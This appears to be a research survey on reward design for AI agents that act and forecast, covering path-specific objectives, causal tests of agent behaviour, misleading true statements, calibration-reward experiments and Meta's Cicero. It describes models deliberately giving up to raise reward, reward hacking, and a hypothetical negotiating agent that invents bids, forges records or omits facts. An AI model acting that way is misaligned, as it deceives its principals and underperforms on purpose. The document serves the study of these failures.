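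Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, and a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, but the system still has a reason to show posts that the user likes.

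### Scoring only the permitted paths

The manufacturer can lock its purchasing system, but it can't close the path through the supplier's beliefs, because a negotiator has to send messages. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving such paths open and changing how the developer calculates the reward. The paper calls a variable *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Examples include a person's political beliefs, the market price of an asset, and a performance measure that another agent uses, which is much like a report.

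Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the diagram and mark the delicate variables. The permitted paths are those that avoid them.
2. Choose a *baseline action*, something acceptable that the agent could have done instead.
3. Work out the values that the delicate variables would have had under the baseline action. These are their natural values.
4. For each action the agent might take, calculate the score with the delicate variables at their natural values and everything else responding to the action.
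5. Train the agent to maximise this score, which is its *path-specific objective*.

Ordinary training maximises the expected value of *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the state of the delicate variables after action *a*. The path-specific objective is *U*(*a*, *Z*(*b*)), where *b* is the baseline action.

In the contract example, the delicate variables are the supplier's belief about rivals and whether the status field matches the paperwork. The baseline is a standard offer, no mention of rivals, and honest record-keeping. Suppose the standard offer has a 50% chance of success, faster payment raises this to 70%, and an invented rival bid adds 20 or 30 percentage points.

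| What the agent does | Ordinary expected score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard offer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Faster payment | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard offer and invented bid | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Faster payment and invented bid | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Standard offer and false entry | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The agent should forge the entry to maximize the ordinary score, but offer faster payment to maximize the path-specific score. Lying neither raises nor lowers the path-specific score, since faster payment scores 0.70 with or without the invented bid. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way may still affect delicate variables as a side effect. A manufacturer that wants no false claims would need to penalize them separately.

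A genuine rival bid is harder to handle. The agent may mention it but would get no credit for doing so, because the calculation fixes what the supplier believes about rivals. The developer could permit the effects of true statements and exclude only the effects of false ones. This would require a way to judge which statements are true, and a true but misleading statement would still earn full credit.

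Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The long route gives a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If the agent's calculation instead treats the person as always on the path, the short route stays blocked whatever the agent does, so it takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to deceive the supplier might still take advantage of a false rumour that it did not start.

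### Forecasts under a path-specific objective

The same calculation can avoid the impossibility result for events that the agent should leave alone. In the strike example, the agent gained by calming the dispute. If the developer instead scores the forecast against what would have happened without the agent's interference, the best expected reward is the same whether or not the agent interferes, and the agent earns it by stating the original 30%. The impossibility result doesn't apply because the score no longer depends on the actual outcome. However, once the agent has interfered, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

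This works less well for the contract, where the signature is both the assigned outcome and the event the agent forecasts. The developer could pay the success reward on the actual signature and compute the Brier penalty from the signature that the baseline offer would have produced. With penalty weight *k*, actual chance *p* and baseline chance *q*, an honest agent's expected score is *p* − *kq*(1 − *q*). This rises with *p* for every *k*, so the agent never gains by failing deliberately. But its forecast now describes the baseline offer instead of the actual negotiation. If the standard offer has a 50% chance and the agent is on course for 90%, its best report is 50%, and the manufacturer pays for a deposit that it probably doesn't need. The developer can't fix this by using the agent's actual negotiating as the baseline, because the baseline must not depend on the action being scored. For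 assigned outcomes, keeping *k* at or below 1 seems the better remedy.

### What the method needs from outside

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate natural values. A developer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or freeze the variable at its current value. Freezing is the simplest, but it would give the wrong value if the supplier read about a real competitor on Wednesday. For tasks with several steps, experiments alone cannot generally identify the path-specific effect, so the developer needs further assumptions or a simulator, which for the manufacturer would mean a realistic simulated supplier.

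Farquhar and colleagues tested all three options in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each option slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended effects are mostly harmless, which the researchers call stability and consider hard to prove.

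Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that choosing a baseline and delicate variables involves hidden value judgments. For example, a baseline of "no recommender" is unclear, since a user might instead see random posts, a competitor's posts or no posts at all. They also point out that a system that chooses maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless without an incentive to do so.

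Developers also have to preserve the wanted influences while blocking the others. *Resist and Update* (2026) treats evidence as a permitted influence on a language model's reports, and pressure, phrasing and prestige as forbidden ones. When the researchers trained a model only to resist pressure, it also almost stopped responding to evidence.

So a path-specific objective can enforce a distinction between permitted and forbidden influence, but the distinction has to come from the task. The manufacturer must first decide that better payment terms are acceptable and invented bids are not. A developer who can't get such a decision might choose not to reward any downstream effects, which a later section covers.

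### Testing which path a trained agent uses

A developer also needs to know how a trained agent gets its results, which success rates can hide. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, studied two agents in a small grid world with a key, a door and a reward behind the door. The door was open in some runs and closed in others. Agent A had trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed doors. Agent A collected the reward in 97.7% of runs and agent B in 99.1%.

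The researchers wanted to know whether the state of the door affected the reward by changing whether the agent picked up the key. They first controlled whether the agent took the key. With it, agent A succeeded 97.9% of the time, and without it 49.7%. They then controlled the door. Agent A took the key in 99.8% of runs with a closed door and 51.3% with an open one, while agent B took it more than 99% of the time in both cases. Combining the two steps for agent A gives

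closed door: 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978

open door: 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744

The difference, 0.2338 before rounding, is the effect along the path from door to key to reward. For agent B, this effect is 0.0014. So agent A adjusts to the door, while agent B fetches the key whether or not the door is open. The 0.744 is a term in this calculation, not a success rate; agent A succeeded in 99.5% of runs with an open door.

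In another of their tests, one agent trained in mazes where the floor type always indicated which side the reward was on. It found the reward about 99% of the time. When the researchers moved the reward without changing the floor, this agent's success rate fell to about 50%, while an agent trained on all combinations of floor type and reward side stayed above 99%.

A developer could test the purchasing agent in a similar way, by replaying its negotiations with a simulated supplier and deleting every claim about rivals. If the share of negotiations ending in a signature fell from 90% to 70%, those claims would account for 20 percentage points. But the developer has to suspect the claims before testing them. Déletang and colleagues say that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they don't know how to automate it. They also give no confidence intervals.

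More recent experiments on language models mostly examine the start of the path, where something leads a model to act or report as it does. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) had a model choose how to report on a fictional character's investments, and varied the character's payoff separately from the model's own score. The model's score shifted its reporting preference by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while the character's payoff shifted it by 1 and 3 points. The comparison is exploratory, partly because the two stakes were not comparable in size.

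However, incentives that exist only in a prompt may have little effect. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that incentives changed behaviour in bargaining and committee tasks, where they were built into the task. They made little difference in an inbox-sorting task that only stated them, as the researchers had predicted. A developer therefore learns little from telling an agent that it will gain from lying and then seeing no lies.

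An agent's written reasoning is also part of the path to its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a model's second-choice action into its reasoning partway through. The inserted action always became the first choice if the original first choice had a probability below 70% at that point, and did so 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. An agent's reasoning should therefore reveal something about why it acts, but probably less once it strongly favours one action.

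### A true message that misleads

Suppose the agent tells the manufacturer on Wednesday that the supplier's sales director has approved the price. This is true, but the agent leaves out that the supplier's lawyers object to the delivery clause. The manufacturer decides not to pay the second supplier's deposit. On Friday, with no alternative, it gives way on the clause, the supplier signs, and the agent gets its full score.

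A test for false statements would miss this. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of someone trying to keep a person off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission, which leaves out relevant facts, and *pragmatic distortion*, which misleads through technically true statements. Wednesday's message arguably involves both omission and distortion. All 50 benchmarks in the paper's survey test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion, so an agent could do well on most existing tests and still send such messages.

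Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use the older term *paltering* for literally true statements intended to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. They found that training on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful. One of their measures compares a model's claims with the probability it internally assigns to them. Wednesday's message would pass that test, because the agent has good reason to believe that the director approved the price. They used a second model to judge whether statements were paltering or otherwise misleading, and it matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. But the raters often disagreed with one another, scoring only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

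Whether the message is deceptive also depends on whether deception requires intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, most definitions require that the sender intend to cause a belief the sender thinks is false. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which they analyse in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) does not require intent and defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under that definition, one message would not be enough, but a habit of leaving out objections would. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also does not require intent, but it does require that the receiver's response benefit the system. Here it does, because the manufacturer's weaker position leads to the signature.

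Covertness matters less in this case, since the manufacturer doesn't know about the omission. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues against relying too heavily on covertness, because guilt trips can be manipulative even when the target recognizes them.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once some alternative was guaranteed to bring it about. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys his neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were getting the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs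 from its decision through that outcome to its score, which is also the condition for a control incentive.

To apply this, a developer could rerun Wednesday's report after telling the agent that the manufacturer has already ruled out the deposit. If the agent now mentions the lawyers' objection, it probably omitted the objection earlier to influence that decision. But changing the prompt can affect the agent in other ways. In one of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The user's added statement may instead have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

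The message was misleading to the manufacturer whatever the agent intended. The agent's intent matters more when deciding how to fix the problem. If the agent left out the objection because its training favoured short updates, the developer can require it to list open objections. If the agent left it out to raise its score, the developer probably also has to change how the agent is scored.

### Four questions about a score

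These questions are a synthesis of the results and definitions above, not a published test.

1. What did the principal assign? The manufacturer asked for a signature and allowed faster payment. It did not ask for a strike or for the end of one, so the agent should not earn anything by causing either.
2. Who relies on the report, and for what decision? The manufacturer uses Wednesday's forecast to decide on a deposit, so the forecast has to reflect what the agent expects to achieve by Friday. A forecast of what a standard offer would achieve could be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision.
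3. Which path carried the effect? Telling faster payment from an invented bid or a false entry takes a record of what the agent did, and sometimes a rerun with one path blocked.
4. Would the report still inform a reader who knew how the agent produced it? A crowdsourcing worker's promise to take a photograph at noon passes, because it still tells the requester when to expect the photograph. A 10% forecast from an agent that plans to ignore the supplier's lawyer fails, even if it proves accurate, because it tells the manufacturer about the agent's plan and nothing about the supplier. Wednesday's message fails too, since a manufacturer that knew what the agent had left out would no longer take the approved price as a sign that the deal was nearly done.

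## Experiments that train models on success and stated confidence together

The simplest agent that both acts and forecasts is a language model that answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be right. The answer is its action and the stated confidence is its report. The model has nobody to mislead and no records to edit, but it can always give a wrong answer on purpose. These experiments therefore test whether training teaches it to do so when the reward favours failure.

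Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the *k* = 1 reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each come with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. They removed neither, one or both of these two paragraphs from the training questions, so the model sometimes had to answer with incomplete evidence. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for right answers only and asked it for its confidence afterwards.

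They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness alone had an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. Claiming certainty on every answer would have given the same error, since 37% of the answers were wrong. The model trained for both correctness and calibrated confidence had an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03.

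The stated confidence also became more informative. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.69. On six datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the combined reward led to slightly higher accuracy and a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 without it.

This matches the theory's prediction for *k* = 1 but doesn't test its prediction that larger weights lead to deliberate failure. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that permit deliberate failure, but showed no concrete evidence of deliberate failure on practical datasets.

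### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues compared 13 rewards. Their most complete results are for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath), on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA like the one above. They also ran some of the experiments on Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters and on Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google.

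The 3-billion-parameter model was first trained on about 1,000 of its own responses to learn the answer format. It then trained for 500 steps, each with 64 questions and eight attempts per question. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise its score and explained that higher confidence would raise the score for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. It didn't include the formula, so the model had to learn by trial and error whether giving up would raise its score.

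When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score, with no added reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four datasets. Calibration was still nearly perfect, with an error of about 0.005, equal to the lowest confidence the format allowed.

The modified HotpotQA gives the clearest evidence on combined rewards. Easy questions kept both useful paragraphs, medium questions kept one, and hard questions kept neither, so the model had to answer the hard ones from memory.

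| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Success and Brier, *k* = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success and Brier, *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Success and logarithm, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Success and logarithm, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With *k* = 2, the model gave 54% fewer right answers than the success-only model on hard questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 16% fewer on easy ones. In percentage points, accuracy fell most on medium questions, partly because the success-only model had fewer right answers to lose on hard ones. The full-weight logarithm reduced accuracy more than the double-weight Brier penalty, which fits the thresholds derived earlier of about 65% for the logarithm and 50% for the Brier penalty. Accuracy barely changed under the two rewards that don't favour failure at any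 confidence the model could state.

By the end of training, the model sometimes responded "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Under a reward that favours failure, this is the best possible response to a question it will probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues' figures also show whether giving up increased the average reward, which under *k* = 2 is accuracy minus twice the Brier score. The model trained on that reward averaged 0.286 − 2 × 0.1185 = 0.049 per question. The *k* = 1 model, which kept trying, would have averaged only 0.417 − 2 × 0.2043 = 0.008 under the same reward. It would have scored slightly higher than the *k* = 2 model on easy questions (0.185 against 0.180) but lower on medium ones (−0.043 against −0.003). Most of the gain from giving up must therefore have come from the hard questions, as the theory predicts.

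A developer could easily miss this, because the model's accuracy on these questions rose slightly, from 27.9% before reinforcement learning to 28.6% after training with *k* = 2. The model improved on easy questions and got worse on medium ones. The damage is visible only in comparison with the success-only run, which reached 42.0%. The calibration figures would also have been reassuring, because the *k* = 2 model had a lower calibration error than the *k* = 1 model (0.041 against 0.064) and a higher AUROC (0.89 against 0.75). Giving up improves both measures, since "Unknown" is a wrong answer and a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated for it.

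### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

Reinforcement learning on language models is often unstable, and a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward's incentives. Tan and colleagues had to change the training algorithm for Gemma 4 because training was unstable. They report one figure per reward and dataset, with no spread across repeated runs, so any single result could be a fluke. But chance does not easily explain why the losses on the modified HotpotQA grew with difficulty, or why the same penalties did no harm at lower weights.

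Bad formatting is also an unlikely cause. When the model's output was unreadable at test time, the researchers asked it again for just the answer and the confidence. They report low rates of invalid output in most cases. The main exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, which is one reason to put less weight on that run.

A more serious possibility is that some rewards give the model too little incentive to learn, because they favour success only weakly when stated confidence is low. The table below shows the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer at 10% stated confidence, calculated from the reward formulas, alongside accuracy on DeepMath.

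| Reward | Gain from being right at 10% confidence | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1.00 | 42.4% |
| Success and logarithm, weight 0.19 | 0.59 | 43.3% |
| Success and Brier, *k* = 1 | 0.20 | 40.6% |
| *c* if right, *c* + ln(1 − *c*) if wrong | 0.11 | 26.4% |
| Success and Brier, *k* = 2 | −0.60 | 0.0% |
| Success and logarithm, weight 1 | −1.20 | 0.0% |

Five other rewards, with gains between 0.14 and 0.78, led to accuracies between 39% and 43%. The fourth reward in the table never favours failure, yet accuracy was 16 points lower than with the success-only reward. So a model that ends up below the success-only baseline hasn't necessarily learned to fail on purpose.

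The model's accuracy before reinforcement learning helps to separate the two explanations. It solved 16.3% of DeepMath problems at that point. Training with the fourth reward raised this to 26.4%, so the model did learn, but less than it could have. Training with *k* = 2 lowered it to 0.02%. A weak incentive to improve wouldn't by itself make a model stop solving problems it could already solve.

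However, the collapse on DeepMath went further than the incentive to fail can explain, so deliberate failure and poor training dynamics probably both contributed. Under *k* = 2 the best policy was to keep answering the easier problems and give up on the rest. Even the *k* = 1 model would have earned about 0.06 per problem on the easiest third, while always giving up earns nothing. Training probably got stuck because the model began by stating about 93% confidence while being right 16% of the time. The quickest way to raise its reward was to state much lower numbers. Once it stated less than 25%, a right answer scored worse than a wrong one, and it could no longer learn that some problems were worth solving.

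On BigMath, a model that could have gained by failing mostly kept trying. With *k* = 2, it solved 31.9% of the hardest third of problems, compared with 32.3% when trained on success alone. Its average reward on those problems was 0.319 − 2 × 0.210 = −0.10, so it would have done better to give up on all of them. It may have kept trying because it couldn't tell which problems it would get wrong. Its stated confidence averaged about 46% on problems that it solved 32% of the time. Difficult mathematics problems have no warning sign as obvious as the missing paragraphs in the modified HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when deliberate failure appears to future work.

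Whether "Unknown" counts as a failure is also debatable. When both useful paragraphs are missing, many users would prefer it to a guess that is right one time in five. Tan and colleagues count abstentions as wrong and acknowledge that they don't settle which behaviour is better. The objection is weaker for medium questions, where the model gave up nearly half of the right answers it could have given. It hardly applies to DeepMath, where the problems have definite answers and the model stopped solving even the easy ones.

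Giving up earned more reward on some questions, and training reinforced it, which can happen without the model planning to fail. A developer could test whether the model still had the ability by briefly training the *k* = 2 model on right answers alone. If accuracy recovered within a few steps, the model had probably stopped trying rather than forgotten how to answer.

### What a safe reward leaves uncorrected

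Rewards that never favour failure can still produce misleading confidences. With *k* = 1 on BigMath, the model looked well calibrated overall, with average confidence within 3 percentage points of its accuracy. But it stated about 86% confidence on the easiest third of the problems, where it was right 95% of the time, and about 50% on the hardest third, where it was right 31% of the time. A manufacturer that consulted such an agent mainly about difficult suppliers would get overly optimistic forecasts.

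Tan and colleagues show that a designer can push these errors in one direction. Some of their rewards penalise confidence that is 20 points too low more than confidence that is 20 points too high, and others do the opposite. On BigMath, average overconfidence was 32 points when models were trained on success alone. It fell to 18 points with a reward that penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence, and to less than 1 point with the reward that penalises overconfidence most. The latter is the *c* and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) pair, which greatly reduced accuracy on DeepMath. A principal who fears overconfident reports may therefore have to accept an agent that learns less.

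### Agents that search before they answer

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answering from memory with the same model trained to use a tool. On general-knowledge questions that both versions got wrong, average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.95 when the model could search. On mathematics problems, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.89 when it could run code. They suggest the tools differ because failed code produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. An agent that reads a supplier's emails is probably closer to the search agent.

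They then trained three search agents, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using several rewards for success and confidence. With *k* = 1, accuracy was lower than with the ordinary success reward in eight of nine comparisons. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent scored 22.3%, compared with 43.1% under the ordinary reward. Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, because the agent scored 34.3% with search before any reinforcement learning.

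Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. The proof that *k* = 1 never favours failure may not apply here, because it assumes that the agent reports its true chance of success, and these agents seem to have used almost nothing but the two ends of the scale. That may also be why the result differs from the experiments in which *k* = 1 did little harm. The 3-billion-parameter agent's Brier score and calibration error on Natural Questions were both 0.091, and the two measures coincide when every stated confidence is 0 or 100%. In Tan and colleagues' *k* = 1 run on the modified HotpotQA, the Brier score was 0.204 and the calibration error was 0.064.

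Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being right. With *k* = 1, its expected reward is 0.09 if it tries and states 30%. If it can only state 0 or 100%, stating 100% gives an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Stating 0 earns nothing even if the agent is right, because the Brier penalty cancels the success reward. An agent limited to these two reports therefore has no reason to try unless its chance of being right is above 50%. This fits the one comparison in which *k* = 1 didn't lower accuracy, which had the highest baseline, at 61.1%. Xuan and colleagues didn't test this conjecture, but it suggests that with *k* = 1 the success reward may be too small to encourage an agent to try if it reports its confidence crudely.

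Their solution is to put every right answer above every wrong one. An agent that states *c* receives

1 + *β*₁[1 − (1 − *c*)²] if it is right, and −*β*₂*c*² if it is wrong,

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ are positive weights. The least confident right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. The agent with a 30% chance now expects at least 0.3 from trying, even if it states 0.

When both weights equal *β*, this is the weighted Brier reward on a different scale. Dividing it by 1 + *β* gives the earlier formula with *k* = *β*/(1 + *β*), which is always less than 1. When the weights differ, the reward still favours success but no longer favours honesty. If *β*₂ is twice *β*₁, for example, an agent with a 60% chance of success maximises its expected reward by stating 43%. A developer who wants honest reports should therefore keep the weights equal.

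With this reward, accuracy was between 0.7 points lower and 8.2 points higher than with the ordinary success reward. Calibration improved less than with *k* = 1. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent's calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.303, compared with 0.091 for *k* = 1. Part of that difference is probably misleading, because an agent that gives up and says so can easily get a low calibration error. Lowering the weight to *k* = 1/3 also avoided most of the loss of accuracy, which again suggests that the missing margin is the problem.

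The reward proposed by Xuan and colleagues eliminates the "safe failure" loophole, as they say, for an agent that can adjust its confidence, but an agent that remains overconfident can still gain by giving up. With both weights at 1, an agent that has a 10% chance of success and states 90% confidence earns −0.53 on average, while giving up and confidently admitting failure earns 0. Trying and stating 10% would earn 0.11 on average, but the agent has to learn to lower its confidence without also learning to stop trying.

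### A forecast at every step

The manufacturer's agent works for a week and forecasts a result that is still days away. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to this situation. Its main experiment uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent chooses an action and states the chance that the whole episode will succeed. When the episode ends, training scores each stated chance against the final result.

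In each round of training, the agent attempted four tasks six times each. It earned 1 for a successful episode and, at each step, 1 minus the squared difference between its confidence and the result. The constant in the second term doesn't affect what the agent should do, so success and the Brier penalty have equal weight. This puts the reward exactly at the limit of *k* = 1. It doesn't favour failure, but it leaves no more margin than the reward that made Xuan and colleagues' agents so much less accurate.

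Hathidara tested four versions of this reward, each with an extra term that affects how widely confidences spread. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of episodes, and the trained agents in 18.9% to 20.3%. Hathidara trained each version only once, so differences of about a percentage point between versions mean little.

Task success held up, but this is a weak test of whether the reward causes deliberate failure. A control agent rewarded for success and correct formatting, but not for calibration, succeeded in 18.8% of episodes. Since even the control didn't improve, the training was apparently too short or too weak to change success much in either direction.

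Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement in calibration comes from learning the base rate, which is the share of steps that belong to successful episodes. This share is only 5.7% because failed episodes have more steps. The untrained agent stated 47.5% confidence on average, and the trained agents stated 8% to 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

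The first three steps give better evidence of real foresight, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The control showed no clear improvement on either measure. The trained agents had mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail. They were no better than the untrained agent at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The manufacturer's agent, trained this way, might get better at predicting on Monday which suppliers will be difficult, but no better at judging by Wednesday whether this week's talks are going well.

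In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent got better at predicting within the first few steps which attempts would succeed, and its success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. Hathidara couldn't establish whether the predictions improved because of the calibration reward or because the agent more consistently stated a confidence. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 36.9% to 38.1%, and the improvement in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance.

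The design limits the agent's incentive to make its own forecasts come true. Training credits each step with the episode's result and the score of the confidence stated at that step, so it doesn't directly reward an action at step 20 for making a forecast from step 1 accurate. If the manufacturer instead credited every action with the week's total score, the agent could earn reward by ignoring the lawyer's email on Thursday, because that could make Wednesday's pessimistic forecast accurate.

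Hathidara also trained agents on recorded episodes. The agent could no longer affect the results of these episodes, so it could not improve its forecast by failing deliberately. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, although the WebShop test included only about 20 successful steps. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 in ALFWorld, so the agent may have partly learned to recognize how far along the episode was. As with training on settled questions, the agent never sees the consequences of its own new actions.

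### Small models with little to influence

The models in these four studies have roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than the agents a company would now trust with a negotiation. It is hard to say whether larger models would fail selectively more or less often. A stronger model succeeds more often, so it has fewer tasks on which giving up would bring a higher reward than trying. But it may also be better at recognising those tasks, and the contrast between BigMath and the modified HotpotQA suggests that selective failure depends on that ability.

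These models could influence only their own success. Giving up on a question affected nobody else, and no one made a decision based on the stated confidence. The tasks also offered no obvious dishonest way to succeed, such as editing the answer key or deceiving another party. So the experiments are evidence that a badly weighted reward can teach a model to give up on questions it could have answered correctly. They can't show whether an agent would deliberately make a contract fall through for the same reason, or whether a reward that prevents deliberate failure would make it more willing to invent a rival bid.

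## Cicero: an agent that predicts rivals and sends them messages

Meta built Cicero to play the board game Diplomacy, and in 2022 it competed against people online. Unlike the small models in the training experiments, it has rivals whose behaviour it can change. It forecasts what they will do and sends them messages, and its score depends on how they respond.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the early 1900s. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at the same time. An army or fleet can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including a rival's. An attack usually fails against an equally well supported defender, so players make little progress without help. They negotiate for that help, but no agreement is binding. According to Meta, "players can misrepresent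 their plans and double-deal".

Lying to a rival about one's orders is therefore a normal part of the game. But Cicero's designers described it as largely honest, and a company that wanted a similar agent as a negotiator might rely on that description. Most of the argument about Cicero is over whether its messages met that standard, which is stricter than the game's rules.

### From forecasts to messages

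Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The same team gives the details in a supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A message comes about in five steps:

1. Cicero predicts every other player's orders. A model trained on human games estimates which orders people would give in this position after these conversations. A planning algorithm then shifts the estimate towards orders that would serve each player well.
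2. Cicero plans its own orders, choosing those with the highest expected final score against the predicted orders of the other six.
3. It forms an *intent* for each conversation, which is a set of orders for itself and for the recipient. Its own part is what it currently plans to do this turn. For the recipient's part, it takes the orders that the recipient might plausibly give and picks the ones that are best for Cicero.
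4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its latest plan.

The planning algorithm in the first step assumes that each player maximises

expected score − *λ* × (distance from human-like play),

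where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With a large *λ*, Cicero predicts that a rival will do what people usually do after such a conversation, which often means keeping an agreement. With a small *λ*, it predicts that the rival will break the agreement if that pays. Cicero mixes several values, and it has no separate step for deciding whether a rival's message is a lie. For its own orders it uses a lower value than it generally does for its rivals. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to give Cicero more leeway to depart from what people would normally do after the same conversation.

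Teaching the language model to write messages that match a plan was difficult because people lie in Diplomacy. If the designers had labelled each message with the orders its sender actually gave, the model would have learned to promise peace while planning an attack. They instead trained a separate model to infer the orders each message implied. From its training data they removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". A false promise not to attack Belgium would then usually be labelled "no attack", so the language model would learn to make that promise when Cicero's plan was to leave Belgium alone.

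Expert players judged 126 unfiltered messages and found 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that didn't use intents. One filter then checks whether a message makes Cicero's planned orders look less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, only 20 of which contradicted the plan, it removed 65% of the contradictory messages and 24% of the others.

### Choosing messages by their predicted effect

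Another filter uses a forecast of each message's effect. Suppose Cicero, playing Austria, plans to attack Venice and is about to write to Italy. It generates eight candidate messages. For each one, it predicts the orders Italy would give after receiving it, then calculates its own expected score from attacking Venice against those orders. A message that mentions the attack would probably lead Italy to defend, so it gets a lower value than a friendly question about Turkey.

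The filter acts only if the expected scores of the best and worst of the eight candidates differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the seven players average 1/7, or about 0.143. The second condition matters only in weak positions, because 10% of any score above 0.07 is already more than 0.007. Brown and colleagues set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When it acts, it drops the three lowest-scoring candidates and picks at random from the other five.

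So this forecast usually has no effect on which candidate message Cicero sends, and Cicero doesn't try to send the message it predicts will work best. The designers wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Expert players compared pairs of messages, one that the filter had kept and one it had dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

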